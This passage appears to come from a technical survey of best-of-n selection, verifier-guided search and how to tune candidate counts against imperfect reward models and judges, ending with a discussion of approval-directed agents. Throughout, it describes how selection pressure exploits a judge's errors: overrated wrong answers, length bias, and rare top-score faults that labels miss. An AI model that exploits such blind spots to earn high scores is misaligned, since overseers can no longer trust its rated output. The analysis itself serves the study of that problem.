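Grouping equal answers requires a program that recognizes equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Kim and colleagues replaced this program with coin flips and retrained the verifier. Its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%, while a method with fixed vote weights fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. A verifier can evidently learn to ignore unreliable information about which answers agree.

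### Which measure of a judge predicts best-of-n results

Pairwise accuracy is the most common measure of a judge. If ties count as half, it equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Since selection only compares candidates for the same task, both candidates in each pair must come from the same task.

Computing AUROC across mixed tasks can make a useless judge look excellent. Suppose the generator solves the easy half of the problems 90% of the time and the hard half 10% of the time. A judge gives every candidate for an easy problem a score of 0.9 and every candidate for a hard one 0.1. Across all problems its AUROC is 0.90, because most correct candidates belong to easy problems. Within any one problem its AUROC is 0.5, so selecting by its scores is no better than picking at random. The effect was smaller for a language model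 that judged bug fixes on SWE-bench Verified, where Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 across all tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

The Brier score can also improve without the judge getting better at choosing between candidates. It is the average squared difference between the judge's estimated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge that gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being correct has a squared error of 0.81 on that answer, and one that gives it 10% has an error of 0.01. On AIME, Kim and colleagues' verifier roughly halved the Brier score of a simple single-candidate verifier, a larger improvement than its gains in accuracy would suggest. Seeing all the candidates helps a judge recognize that a problem is hard, which improves its probabilities on every candidate but doesn't help it choose between them.

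For two candidates, pairwise accuracy within the task, A, determines the result exactly. If a single candidate is correct with probability p, the chosen one is correct with probability

p + p × (1 − p) × (2A − 1)

With p = 0.5 and A = 0.75, best-of-2 selection is correct 62.5% of the time. For larger n, the judge's mistakes at the top of its score range matter more, and A hardly measures them. The two invented judges in the earlier table of reversals have pairwise accuracies of 73% and 71%, but with 100 candidates they choose correctly 68% and 46% of the time.

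Measuring best-of-n accuracy directly is therefore safer, using tasks with known answers and the generator that will be used. Iyengar used a trial with two to six candidate bug fixes per task to forecast accuracy with up to 16. Forecasts from a model of how the judge scores correct and wrong fixes were off by 3.3 points on average, while those from a simple curve through the trial's best-of-n accuracy were off by 1.6. The step from six candidates to 16 is short, though, and rare mistakes may appear only at larger n.

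## Using a verifier at every step of a solution

So far the judge has scored finished candidates. On a long problem this wastes computation, because a generator that goes wrong at the second step still writes out the rest of the solution. If the judge can score unfinished solutions, the user can drop the weak ones early and use the saved computation on the others.

### Judging steps as well as answers

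A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, wrong or unclear, and trained a PRM to predict the labels. A solution's score was the product of its step scores, so a solution with steps scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 would score 0.51.

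The PRM chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. It beat an outcome model and a majority vote at every n, and its lead grew with n. The PRM and the outcome model had different training data, but training on step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that removed this difference. The labelers had mostly seen wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, which are the wrong solutions most likely to be selected. In the smaller experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

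This was still best-of-n selection, because the PRM ranked finished solutions. To guide a search, a verifier has to judge whether an unfinished solution is likely to succeed, and a correct step can still lead to a dead end. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) raises this objection to ordinary reward models. An outcome value model (OVM) estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and it can be trained using only finished solutions whose final answers are marked right or wrong.

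### A small search

The right answer to the earlier kennel problem is 147 kilograms. Suppose the generator writes four possible first steps and a verifier scores each one. The steps and scores are invented.

| First step | On course for 147? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day | Yes | 0.80 |
| The shepherds eat 5 × 7 = 35 kg a week | No | 0.70 |
| Five dogs eat 5 × 5 = 25 kg a day | No | 0.55 |
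| The bulldogs eat 2 × 3 = 6 kg a day | Yes | 0.40 |

Beam search keeps the best two partial solutions and has the generator continue each of them twice, which makes four again. From the first row, the generator might write "with the bulldogs, 21 kg a day" (0.85) and "that is 105 kg a week" (0.60). If both continuations of the second row score below 0.50, the search drops them and keeps the two from the first row, which can both reach 147.

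If the verifier had scored the first row 0.50, the search would have kept the second and third rows, which are both wrong, and could not have reached 147 unless the generator corrected its mistake. A judge choosing among four finished solutions could underrate the same first step and still pick the right solution because of its later steps.

At each step, the generator writes K partial solutions, the verifier keeps b of them, and the generator continues each of those K/b times. The search ends with b finished solutions. If b equals K, the verifier drops nothing and this is plain repeated sampling. Lookahead search writes a few further steps before scoring each partial solution. Monte Carlo tree search can return to an abandoned branch, but it takes more computation.

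### Why mistakes cost more inside a solution

An invented example shows the appeal and the weakness of guided search. A solution has ten steps, and the generator gets each right 80% of the time, so a single solution is right 11% of the time. Here, a verifier is "95% reliable" if it picks a correct candidate 95% of the time when there is one. The search keeps one partial solution at each step and writes the same total number of steps as best-of-n selection.

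| Where the verifier works | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| At every step, perfect | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| At every step, 95% reliable | 60% | 60% |
| At the end only, perfect | 60% | 99.9% |
| At the end only, 95% reliable | 57% | 95% |

With a perfect verifier, guided search is far better than selection at the end. With a 95% reliable verifier, guided search has to make ten correct choices in a row, while selection at the end involves only one choice. All ten are correct about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and more candidates don't help.

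Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a general upper bound on the chance that a search stays on a path that can still succeed. The bound is a product of per-step chances, so small risks compound over a long solution. Keeping b partial solutions helps, because the search then fails only if b wrong ones outscore every good one. They also assume that verifiers are least accurate in the early steps, when the final answer is furthest away. Wrong rejections also do the most damage in those steps.

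They warn that more candidates per step give wrong steps more chances of a lucky score. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn the same idea into a limit on the number of candidates at each step:

n = 1 + exp( (quality gap)² / (2 × noise variance) )

With a gap of two standard deviations of noise, the limit is about 8 candidates, which is too pessimistic. The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, however many the generator draws. Even then, the verifier picks the correct one out of 8 about 71% of the time, against 12.5% for a random pick. If a fixed share of the candidates is correct, equal normal noise does not reverse the gain at a single step, just as it does not in best-of-n selection. A decline as the search widens must therefore have some other cause, such as a kind of wrong step that the verifier consistently overrates.

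The experiment by Dalal and colleagues fits that reading. They ran beam search with three generators of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, keeping up to four partial solutions and continuing each four times. With a PRM as the verifier, accuracy rose by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single answer. With the generator's own confidence as the score, it changed by +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. Fluent text can get a high confidence score whether or not it is right. The declines are uncertain, since the accuracy after the larger one had a standard error of 3.4 points. The experiment compared beam search with a single answer, not with best-of-n selection using the same amount of compute.

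### Where repeated sampling overtakes the search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling on problems from GSM8K and MATH. They used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators and built the verifiers, which were OVMs and PRMs, from the same two models. In two harder tests, they left one difficulty level of MATH (level 4 or level 5) out of training and tested only on that level. They measured coverage among the finished solutions.

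When each method returned a single solution, the search had higher coverage than repeated sampling, by more than 20 points on GSM8K with the PRM. But repeated sampling gained faster as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, it was ahead of the PRM's search at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH with the OVM, it was ahead at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table shows the search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in points, for DeepSeekMath.

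| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
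| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison favors the search in one way and repeated sampling in another. The search wrote eight continuations for every partial solution it kept, so producing 4 finished solutions took about as much generation as producing 32 by repeated sampling. With equal amounts of generation, the crossover would come earlier. However, coverage assumes that a perfect judge picks from the finished solutions, which removes the verifier's mistakes from repeated sampling but not from the search. The result therefore applies most directly to tasks with a reliable final check, such as formal proofs.

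### What went wrong, and two remedies

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times (4 times on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. They attributed a failure to the generator if some step had no valid candidates, and to the verifier if it had dropped every valid one. With the OVM, they attributed 77% to 89% of failed searches to the verifier, whose errors were most common when few candidates were valid.

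The label counts some weak partial solutions as valid. One with a 5% chance of success has a 56% chance of being labeled valid after 16 attempts, and a verifier that drops it hasn't made much of a mistake. But a second test supports the same conclusion. As the number of candidates for the first step grew, a perfect selector would have kept a valid one on more problems, while the real verifiers improved little or got worse.

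The first remedy was soft selection, which samples partial solutions with probability proportional to e^(score/temperature). The second was to finish each partial solution once, have the verifier score the result, and mix that score with the partial solution's original score. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to the share of selections that kept a valid candidate.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, left out | Level 5, left out |
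|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 5.3 |
| Random, temperature 1 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 10.3 |
| Random, temperature 10 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Half original score, half finished-solution score | 1.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Finished-solution score only | 1.8 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |

In the third row, sampling 8 of 64 candidates at temperature 10 kept a valid path more often than taking the verifier's top 8. This sampling is almost random if the verifier's scores run from about 0 to 1, like its training labels, because the best candidate is then only about 11% more likely to be kept than the worst. A likely reason for the result is that the top 8 were often variations on one idea, so a single misjudgment removed all the other ideas. Yu and colleagues measured these gains only at the selection step and didn't show that either remedy closes the gap in coverage.

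Joo and Klabjan address the lack of variety with a rule that adds up the scores of the partial solutions it keeps and subtracts a penalty that grows with their similarity. For two partial solutions, the penalty is B × √(2 + 2s), where s is their similarity from 0 to 1. With B = 0.5, two copies of one idea (s = 1) with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 get a total of 0.79, while two unrelated ideas (s = 0) with scores of 0.90 and 0.70 get 0.89, so the rule keeps the unrelated pair. They report average improvements of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided search, and better results than every rival method in 14 of 16 settings.

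### The case for guided search

Before Yu and colleagues, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar crossover with a PaLM 2 model on MATH. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n selection at small budgets and often fell behind it as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. Lookahead search generally did worse than both at the same budget. Some of the solutions that search selected ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, so the search had evidently found solutions that the PRM overrated.

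Snell and colleagues also sorted the questions into five groups by how often the generator solved them. On the easiest two, beam search got worse with more computation, while best-of-n did not. On the next two, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with search losing most on hard problems. Much of this difference is probably due to what each study measured. Snell and colleagues had the PRM choose the final answer in both methods, while Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which a rare correct solution to a hard problem raises even if no judge would pick it.

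Choosing the best method for each difficulty group nearly matched best-of-n selection with up to four times less computation. This figure is optimistic because it excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 solutions per question.

Later papers report larger gains. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one on mathematics, with a search method chosen to suit the generator, the PRM and the problem. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets. These results show that search can help a small model a lot, but they don't show that checking every step works better than checking finished solutions.

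*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) compares its search method with best-of-n using the same amount of computation. The method forecasts how high the best continuations of each partial solution will score, and puts more computation into the promising ones. It got higher rewards than best-of-n, but these rewards are only the judge's scores, and the paper leaves the effect of the judge's errors to future work.

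However, Joo and Klabjan cite 2025 experiments by Cinquin and colleagues in which PRM-guided tree search did worse than best-of-n, and the gap widened with depth and on unfamiliar problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with up to 235 billion parameters on AIME and GPQA, and found that wider beams either did not change accuracy or lowered it. Their beams kept the text to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the result is better evidence about using the generator's confidence as a score than about PRMs.

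### What decides between them

Guided search depends on how well the verifier can judge an unfinished candidate. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (Gao, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two image generators with the same data, architecture and training compute. One built a picture patch by patch from the top-left corner, while the other began with a rough version of the whole scene and then refined it. Asked for a potted plant and a donut, the first might start with a piece of wall, and the second with something like a plant. Beam search improved results much more for the second generator and was the best method for it, while best-of-n did better for the first. The test used only 300 image descriptions, but the difference in what a partial picture reveals is a convincing explanation for these results.

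Mathematical solutions fall in between. A verifier can often detect an arithmetic slip in a first step but can rarely predict whether a valid substitution will simplify the problem. Even a proof checker doesn't show whether the proof is getting closer to its goal.

Guided search is better when the generator almost never completes a correct solution and the user can generate only a few, because it concentrates the work on promising partial solutions. Repeated sampling is safer when there are many candidates and a reliable final check, because an early mistake by the verifier cannot remove every correct solution. When the same imperfect verifier must also choose the final answer, the best evidence comes from Snell and colleagues, who found that guided search did better on moderately hard problems and best-of-n on easy ones.

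That evidence is from 2024, and nearly all the direct comparisons use small or older generators. Newer reasoning models often correct their own mistakes, so a wrong step is less likely to spoil the answer than these experiments assume. A verifier that rejects a solution at its first mistake could discard one that the generator was about to repair.

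## How many candidates to draw and how sharply to select

The best number of candidates depends on the judge. In the earlier examples it was about 5 for one faulty judge and about 1,400 for another, and with a perfect judge there is no upper limit. Aouad and colleagues proposed a rule for how fast n should grow with a reward model's training data, but it gives no starting value. Users therefore have to find a good n for their own judge and tasks, and most methods need some candidates whose true quality is known.

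### Tuning n on labeled candidates

The most direct way to choose n is to draw many candidates for tasks with known answers, have the judge score them, and calculate how good the selected candidate would have been at each n. The calculation needs no new draws, because the chance that the highest-scored of n candidates falls in the bottom fraction u of the judge's ranking is u^n.

Suppose a labeled sample of essays shows this relation between the judge's ranking and true quality. The figures are invented.

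| Place in the judge's ranking | Average true marks |
|---|---|
| Bottom 50% | 50 |
| 50% to 90% | 60 |
| 90% to 99% | 70 |
| Top 1% | 40 |

The best of 10 comes from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, and from the band below it with probability 0.99^10 − 0.9^10, or 55.6%. Weighting the marks by these probabilities gives the average for each n:

| n | 1 | 5 | 13 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
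| Average true marks | 55.7 | 62.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 51.0 |

The peak is at 13 candidates. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds such a peak by solving an equation instead of trying every n. It converts each judge's score to a position u between 0 and 1 in the ranking, and looks for the n at which

average over u of q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n − 1) = 0

where q(u) is the true quality of candidates at position u. The left side is the rate at which average quality changes as n grows. The factor (1 + n ln u) is positive above u = e^(−1/n) and negative below it, so a slightly larger n moves probability from candidates below that position to candidates above it. At n = 13 the dividing line is at 0.926. At n = 100 it is at 0.990, so whether to go beyond 100 candidates depends mainly on the quality of the judge's top 1%.

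This means that tuning large values of n takes many labels. A random sample of 1,000 labeled candidates has only about ten in the top 1%, so the estimate of their average quality may be quite uncertain. HedgeTune also relies on the theorem that the curve turns at most once, which doesn't hold for some judges. Calculating the whole curve from the same labels takes almost no extra computation and would show a second turn.

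### Choosing less sharply

A user who has already drawn 100 candidates can limit the damage from a faulty judge by sometimes choosing a candidate that doesn't have the top score. Soft best-of-n, which Khattar and colleagues used for their robot, picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score of i), where λ is the setting they called β.

HedgeTune can also tune λ. When n is large, the best λ is the one at which score and quality are uncorrelated among the returned outputs. If the correlation is positive, a larger λ would help, and if it is negative, λ is too large.

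In the essay example, soft selection from a very large number of candidates gets at most about 63.6 marks, almost the same as the best of 13. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, soft selection with a well-chosen λ likewise reached the peak of the ordinary curve and stayed there. So soft selection mainly helps when n is too large. Someone free to choose n can get about the same quality by drawing fewer candidates, which also uses less compute. With a small n, there may be no λ strong enough to reach the peak.

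Best-of-Poisson, from the same paper, makes the number of candidates random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one candidate, generates that many candidates, and returns the highest-scoring one. With μ = 9 it draws 10 candidates on average, usually between about 5 and 15.

Best-of-Poisson approximates the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence, which comes from multiplying each output's probability by e^(λ × score). Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, because it would require a sum over every possible output. For the same average score, measured as a position in the ranking, best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the optimum. Ordinary best-of-n is about 0.02 nats above the optimum for n = 2 and 0.005 for n = 10. The practical advantage of best-of-Poisson is that μ can take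 any positive value, while n has to be a whole number.

Khalaf and colleagues tested the three methods on reward models with deliberate and with natural errors. In the simulation described earlier, the judge is wrong only about its top-scoring answers. Even when the errors were limited to the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ gave about 10% more true quality than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. They also trained judges with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons made by a larger reward model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Each judge scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning avoided the fall in true quality wherever there was one. When a judge's higher scores consistently went with lower true quality, the best λ was zero, which means picking at random.

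All three methods need true scores for the calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use, and then using them to tune the cheaper judge once.

### Stopping without any labels

Yano and colleagues propose a way to stop drawing candidates early using only the judge's scores. Their method builds on the fact that a wrong answer eventually gets the highest score if wrong answers' scores have a wider spread than correct answers' scores. The user doesn't know which candidates are correct, but the scores often form two overlapping groups.

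After each new candidate, the method fits two normal distributions to all the scores so far. It treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers and the other as the scores of wrong answers. If the lower distribution has the wider spread, the method calculates the crossover point n* from the formula given earlier and stops once it has drawn at least n* candidates. It then returns the highest-scoring candidate. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation behind the formula is too inaccurate for smaller samples.

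The table shows results for a planned budget of 8,192 candidates per problem, on the same collection of published answers as before. The third column covers only the problems where drawing more candidates eventually lowers accuracy.

| Judge | Accuracy on all problems, without → with stopping | Accuracy on problems with a reversal | Candidates saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% → 37.3% | 3.7% → 7.9% | 28% |
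| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% → 37.6% | 17.9% → 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% → 39.4% | 4.9% → 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute for AI, 8 billion | 34.3% → 35.0% | 5.7% → 11.6% | 32% |

The savings are useful because accuracy barely drops, but the stopping rule protects only weakly against reversals. With the smallest Skywork judge, accuracy on the reversal problems was still 15.8% at 32 candidates, about twice the accuracy under the stopping rule. Stopping every problem at 32 candidates would have protected those problems better but lowered overall accuracy from 37.3% to 32.6%.

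One reason is that n* can be much larger than the best n, as in the earlier example, where the rule would stop at 259 candidates instead of about 15.

The method can also mistake wrong answers for correct ones. The judges gave wrong answers the higher average score in 11% of cases. Most of these cases do no harm because the rule doesn't stop. Stopping does harm when the correct answers also have the wider spread, since accuracy would have recovered with more candidates. That happened in 1.4% of cases, and requiring the two averages to differ by at least one point reduced it to 0.4%. These low rates come from judges that were mostly good. If every candidate for a problem is wrong, the fit still produces two groups, and the user can't tell from the scores that neither contains a correct answer.

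### Marking down unfamiliar candidates

Many of a reward model's worst mistakes are on answers unlike those it learned from, so a pessimistic judge lowers the scores of such answers. Huang and colleagues proposed one version in 2025 that keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the generator's own. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that this method stops quality from falling as n grows, but usually struggles to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Yu, Wu and Block say it struggles because it penalizes every unusual answer equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge it.

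Their own method, called caution, gives each candidate a separate penalty. It uses the internal representation that the reward model forms of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. A small second network learns to predict this representation from typical answers. When it later sees an unusual answer, its prediction tends to be poor, and the size of the error becomes the penalty:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

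The idea reverses a technique for training agents to explore, in which a large prediction error earns a bonus for novelty. Training the predictor requires no correctness labels. Yu and colleagues used the generator's own answers to GSM8K training problems as a stand-in for the reward model's training data.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the generator and up to 512 candidates. GSM8K was the only familiar benchmark for the predictor. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each table cell shows the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

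| Judge | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at 512 candidates by 9.6 points. The paper's figures of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative gains, and the second compares the new method's peak with the old method's result at 512. Even with the penalty, the reward model's accuracy at 512 candidates was about 2 points below its peak on each of the two mathematics tests and 7.5 points below on BigBench-Hard.

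On the other two tests, using the penalty alone, which picks the most typical answer, worked better than combining it with the reward model. This reflects the weakness of this reward model more than the strength of the penalty. On GSM8K, the best setting tested also relied mostly on the penalty, giving it a weight of 0.8 out of 1.

In one example from the paper, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to a problem was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers in the format that the generator normally uses.

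Larger predictors matched the reward model's representations about twice as closely but gave slightly lower accuracy, because a predictor that is also accurate on unusual answers can't be used to detect them. Predicting the output of a random network, as the original exploration technique does, worked much worse, reaching at most 74.9% accuracy with 512 candidates.

On a hard problem, however, the generator's usual answer is wrong, and a correct solution may look unusual. Penalizing unusual candidates as a precaution would then lower the score of the correct solution that drawing many samples was meant to find.

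### Small batches and the option of returning nothing

Ordinary best-of-n returns the least bad candidate when all of them are bad. A reward model trained on pairs can't warn the user, because its scores only compare candidates with each other and no particular score means "good enough". Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting labelers reject every candidate they see. The model then fits

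P(people choose candidate i) = e^(score of i) / (1 + sum of e^score over all the candidates)

The 1 stands for rejecting them all, which has a score of 0 by definition. If two candidates score 1.0 and −0.5, people should choose the first 63% of the time, the second 14% of the time and neither 23% of the time. If a candidate with a score above 0 were the only one offered, people would choose it more often than they would reject it.

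Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the training data when labelers often reject everything. Suppose labelers reject both candidates 60% of the time and choose each one 20% of the time. Resampling the data until the three outcomes are equally common would raise every score by about 1.1, and many unacceptable answers would appear acceptable.

With such a judge, the user can split a budget of, say, 32 candidates into four batches of 8. After each batch, the procedure returns the best candidate so far if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise draws the next batch. If no candidate passes, it can return nothing or hand the question to a person. A stricter threshold guards better against bad answers but saves less time, because the procedure stops early less often.

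Rho and Lee tested the method on generating text with a given sentiment, using film reviews from IMDB. With ordinary best-of-n, the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as n rose from 1 to 32. The strict version reduced these failures by 70%, and the lenient version was over 22% faster on average, but a user can't expect both at once because the results come from different settings. Sentiment is also much easier to judge than, for example, whether a program is correct.

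The threshold has to rise with the number of candidates. If a bad candidate has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 32 passes is 48%. Keeping that chance at 2% requires a threshold that only about one bad candidate in 1,600 passes. Returning nothing is most valuable when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. In that case, the best n for a hard problem can be zero.

### More candidates or more checks

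Checking an answer can take as much compute as generating one, so a user with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between the two. Suppose generating a candidate and running one check each take one unit. A candidate is correct 30% of the time, and a check accepts 95% of correct answers and 28% of wrong ones. The judges' mistakes are independent, and a majority of the checks decides whether a candidate is accepted.

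| Checks per candidate | Candidates for 16 units | Success | Candidates for 80 units | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 59% | 40 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 62% | 20 | 69% |
| 5 | 2 | 48% | 13 | 76% |
| 9 | 1 | 30% | 8 | 82% |

Three checks are best with a budget of 16 units, and nine are best with 80, because at the larger budget drawing more candidates no longer helps and only better checking can improve the result. If the judges always made the same mistakes, extra checks would gain nothing at either budget.

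In 2025, Singhi and colleagues fitted a rule for splitting a budget between generating solutions and having a model check them by reasoning in writing. The number of solutions grows as budget^0.57 and the number of checks on each solution as budget^0.39, so ten times the budget allows 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks on each. A rule like this can't be right for every judge, because the best split depends on how many mistakes the checks share.

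SPLIT, a planner by Iyengar, calculates the split for each case from a labeled pilot. Its inputs are:

- a set of tasks, typically with 8 to 64 candidates each, marked right or wrong
- the judge's verdicts or scores on those candidates
- the cost of a candidate from each generator and of a check
- the budget per task

From the pilot it estimates how task difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, how often the judge accepts correct and wrong candidates, and how much repeated checks agree. It then lists the possible plans, which set choices such as the generators, their proportions and the number of checks. It predicts each plan's success rate with the formula from the section on pass-or-fail checks and picks the plan with the highest predicted rate.

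Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half. He measured regret, the number of percentage points by which a plan falls short of the best plan in hindsight. A dash means he didn't test the rule in that setting.

| Method | MATH, simulated judge | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, language-model judges | GPQA, language-model judges | SWE-bench Verified |
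|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT, best version | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Always the strongest generator | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – | – |
| Singhi and colleagues' rule, adapted | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 | – |
| Always one check | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 | – |
| Always nine checks | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 | – |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | – | – | – | – | 2.62 |

Across all settings, SPLIT's regret was between 0.02 and 0.8 points, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere. The comparison is somewhat generous to SPLIT, partly because that range holds for a suitable version of the planner in each setting. One version had a regret of 2.36 on SWE-bench Verified because it assumed that the judge was equally accurate on every task, while a version that chose its assumptions from the pilot had 0.56. The losses of about 12 points on MATH arise mostly at small budgets, where those two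 rules required a generator that exceeded the budget and so submitted nothing. Few people would follow a rule that left them with no answer. Iyengar also tested his own adaptation of Singhi and colleagues' rule, outside the setting they designed it for.

SPLIT chose good plans even though its forecasts were inaccurate. On MATH, the largest forecast error among the possible plans at each budget averaged 11.1 points, but SPLIT's regret was only 0.54, because most of the error was the same for every plan and did not change their order. The planner did need to account for shared mistakes, since its regret on MATH tripled to 1.69 when Iyengar made it treat all errors as independent.

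There are several cases in which the planner loses or gains nothing:

- The adapted rule was slightly better on MATH-500 than the version of SPLIT that did best on GPQA, and slightly better on CodeContests with a simulated judge (0.78 against 0.82).
- With CodeContests' real tests, its advantage over always using the strongest generator was within chance.
- When large and small models cost the same per word, simply using the strongest model beat SPLIT by about half a point.
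- For picking the highest-scoring bug fix, a simple curve fitted to the pilot gave better forecasts.
- When the pilot came from old software agents and the test from newer ones, every forecasting method badly underestimated success if the pilot was small.

Iyengar also tried changing the plan during the run. On a pass-or-fail task, more candidates can't help once one has passed, so the user can stop there and use the rest of that task's budget on unsolved tasks. In a simulation on CodeContests, this raised success by 0.56 points on average over the fixed plan. Stopping early without reallocating the leftover budget gave about the same success as the fixed plan and used 5% to 25% less budget.

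### Errors that the labels don't show

None of these methods can correct an error that doesn't show up in the available labels, because tuning n, λ or a budget only finds the setting that scores best on those labels. If the labelers prefer longer essays, like the earlier judge that always picks the longest one, every increase in n will look like an improvement, and tuning will select 10,000 candidates, where the chosen essay is worse than a random one. The same problem arises when the "true" scores come from a larger reward model that shares the smaller one's biases.

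A labeled sample can miss a rare fault even if every label is correct. If one candidate in 1,000 gets the top score by mistake, a sample of 1,000 labeled candidates has a 37% chance of containing no such case. The calibration curve would then rise all the way, and the user would see no reason to stop. Finding no faults in 3,000 labeled candidates shows only, with 95% confidence, that faults are rarer than about one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of meeting one among 100 candidates is still about 10%. Keeping this risk below 10% therefore requires roughly 30 labeled candidates for each candidate drawn.

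Methods that need no labels still have this problem. The two-group fit uses only scores, so it can't detect when the higher-scoring group is wrong. Caution penalizes unfamiliar answers, so a wrong answer of a familiar kind gets almost no penalty. A judge that can return nothing will still accept a bad answer if its labelers would have accepted it.

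## Whether people can pick out work better than they could produce

Tuning a judge requires someone who can tell how good a candidate is, and on hard tasks that person may be less skilled than the generator. Selection could still help, because people often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, just as a diner can tell a good soup from a bad one without being able to cook.

### The argument

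The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discusses a general version of this idea in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. He imagines an AI agent that estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This is best-of-n selection with every possible action as a candidate and the predicted rating as the score.

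The argument that Hugh could get better work this way than by doing it himself rests on three premises:

- The candidates include work better than Hugh's own.
- Hugh ranks candidates better than chance, even among the best ones.
- Hugh's mistakes don't fall mainly on the candidates that selection favours.

Christiano's own claim is more cautious. He writes that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh sets the limit on Arthur's decisions, because Arthur does something only if it looks good to both. But Hugh only has to rate the actions put in front of him, not think of them himself. If he rates better than he produces, the limit he sets is higher than the quality of his own work.

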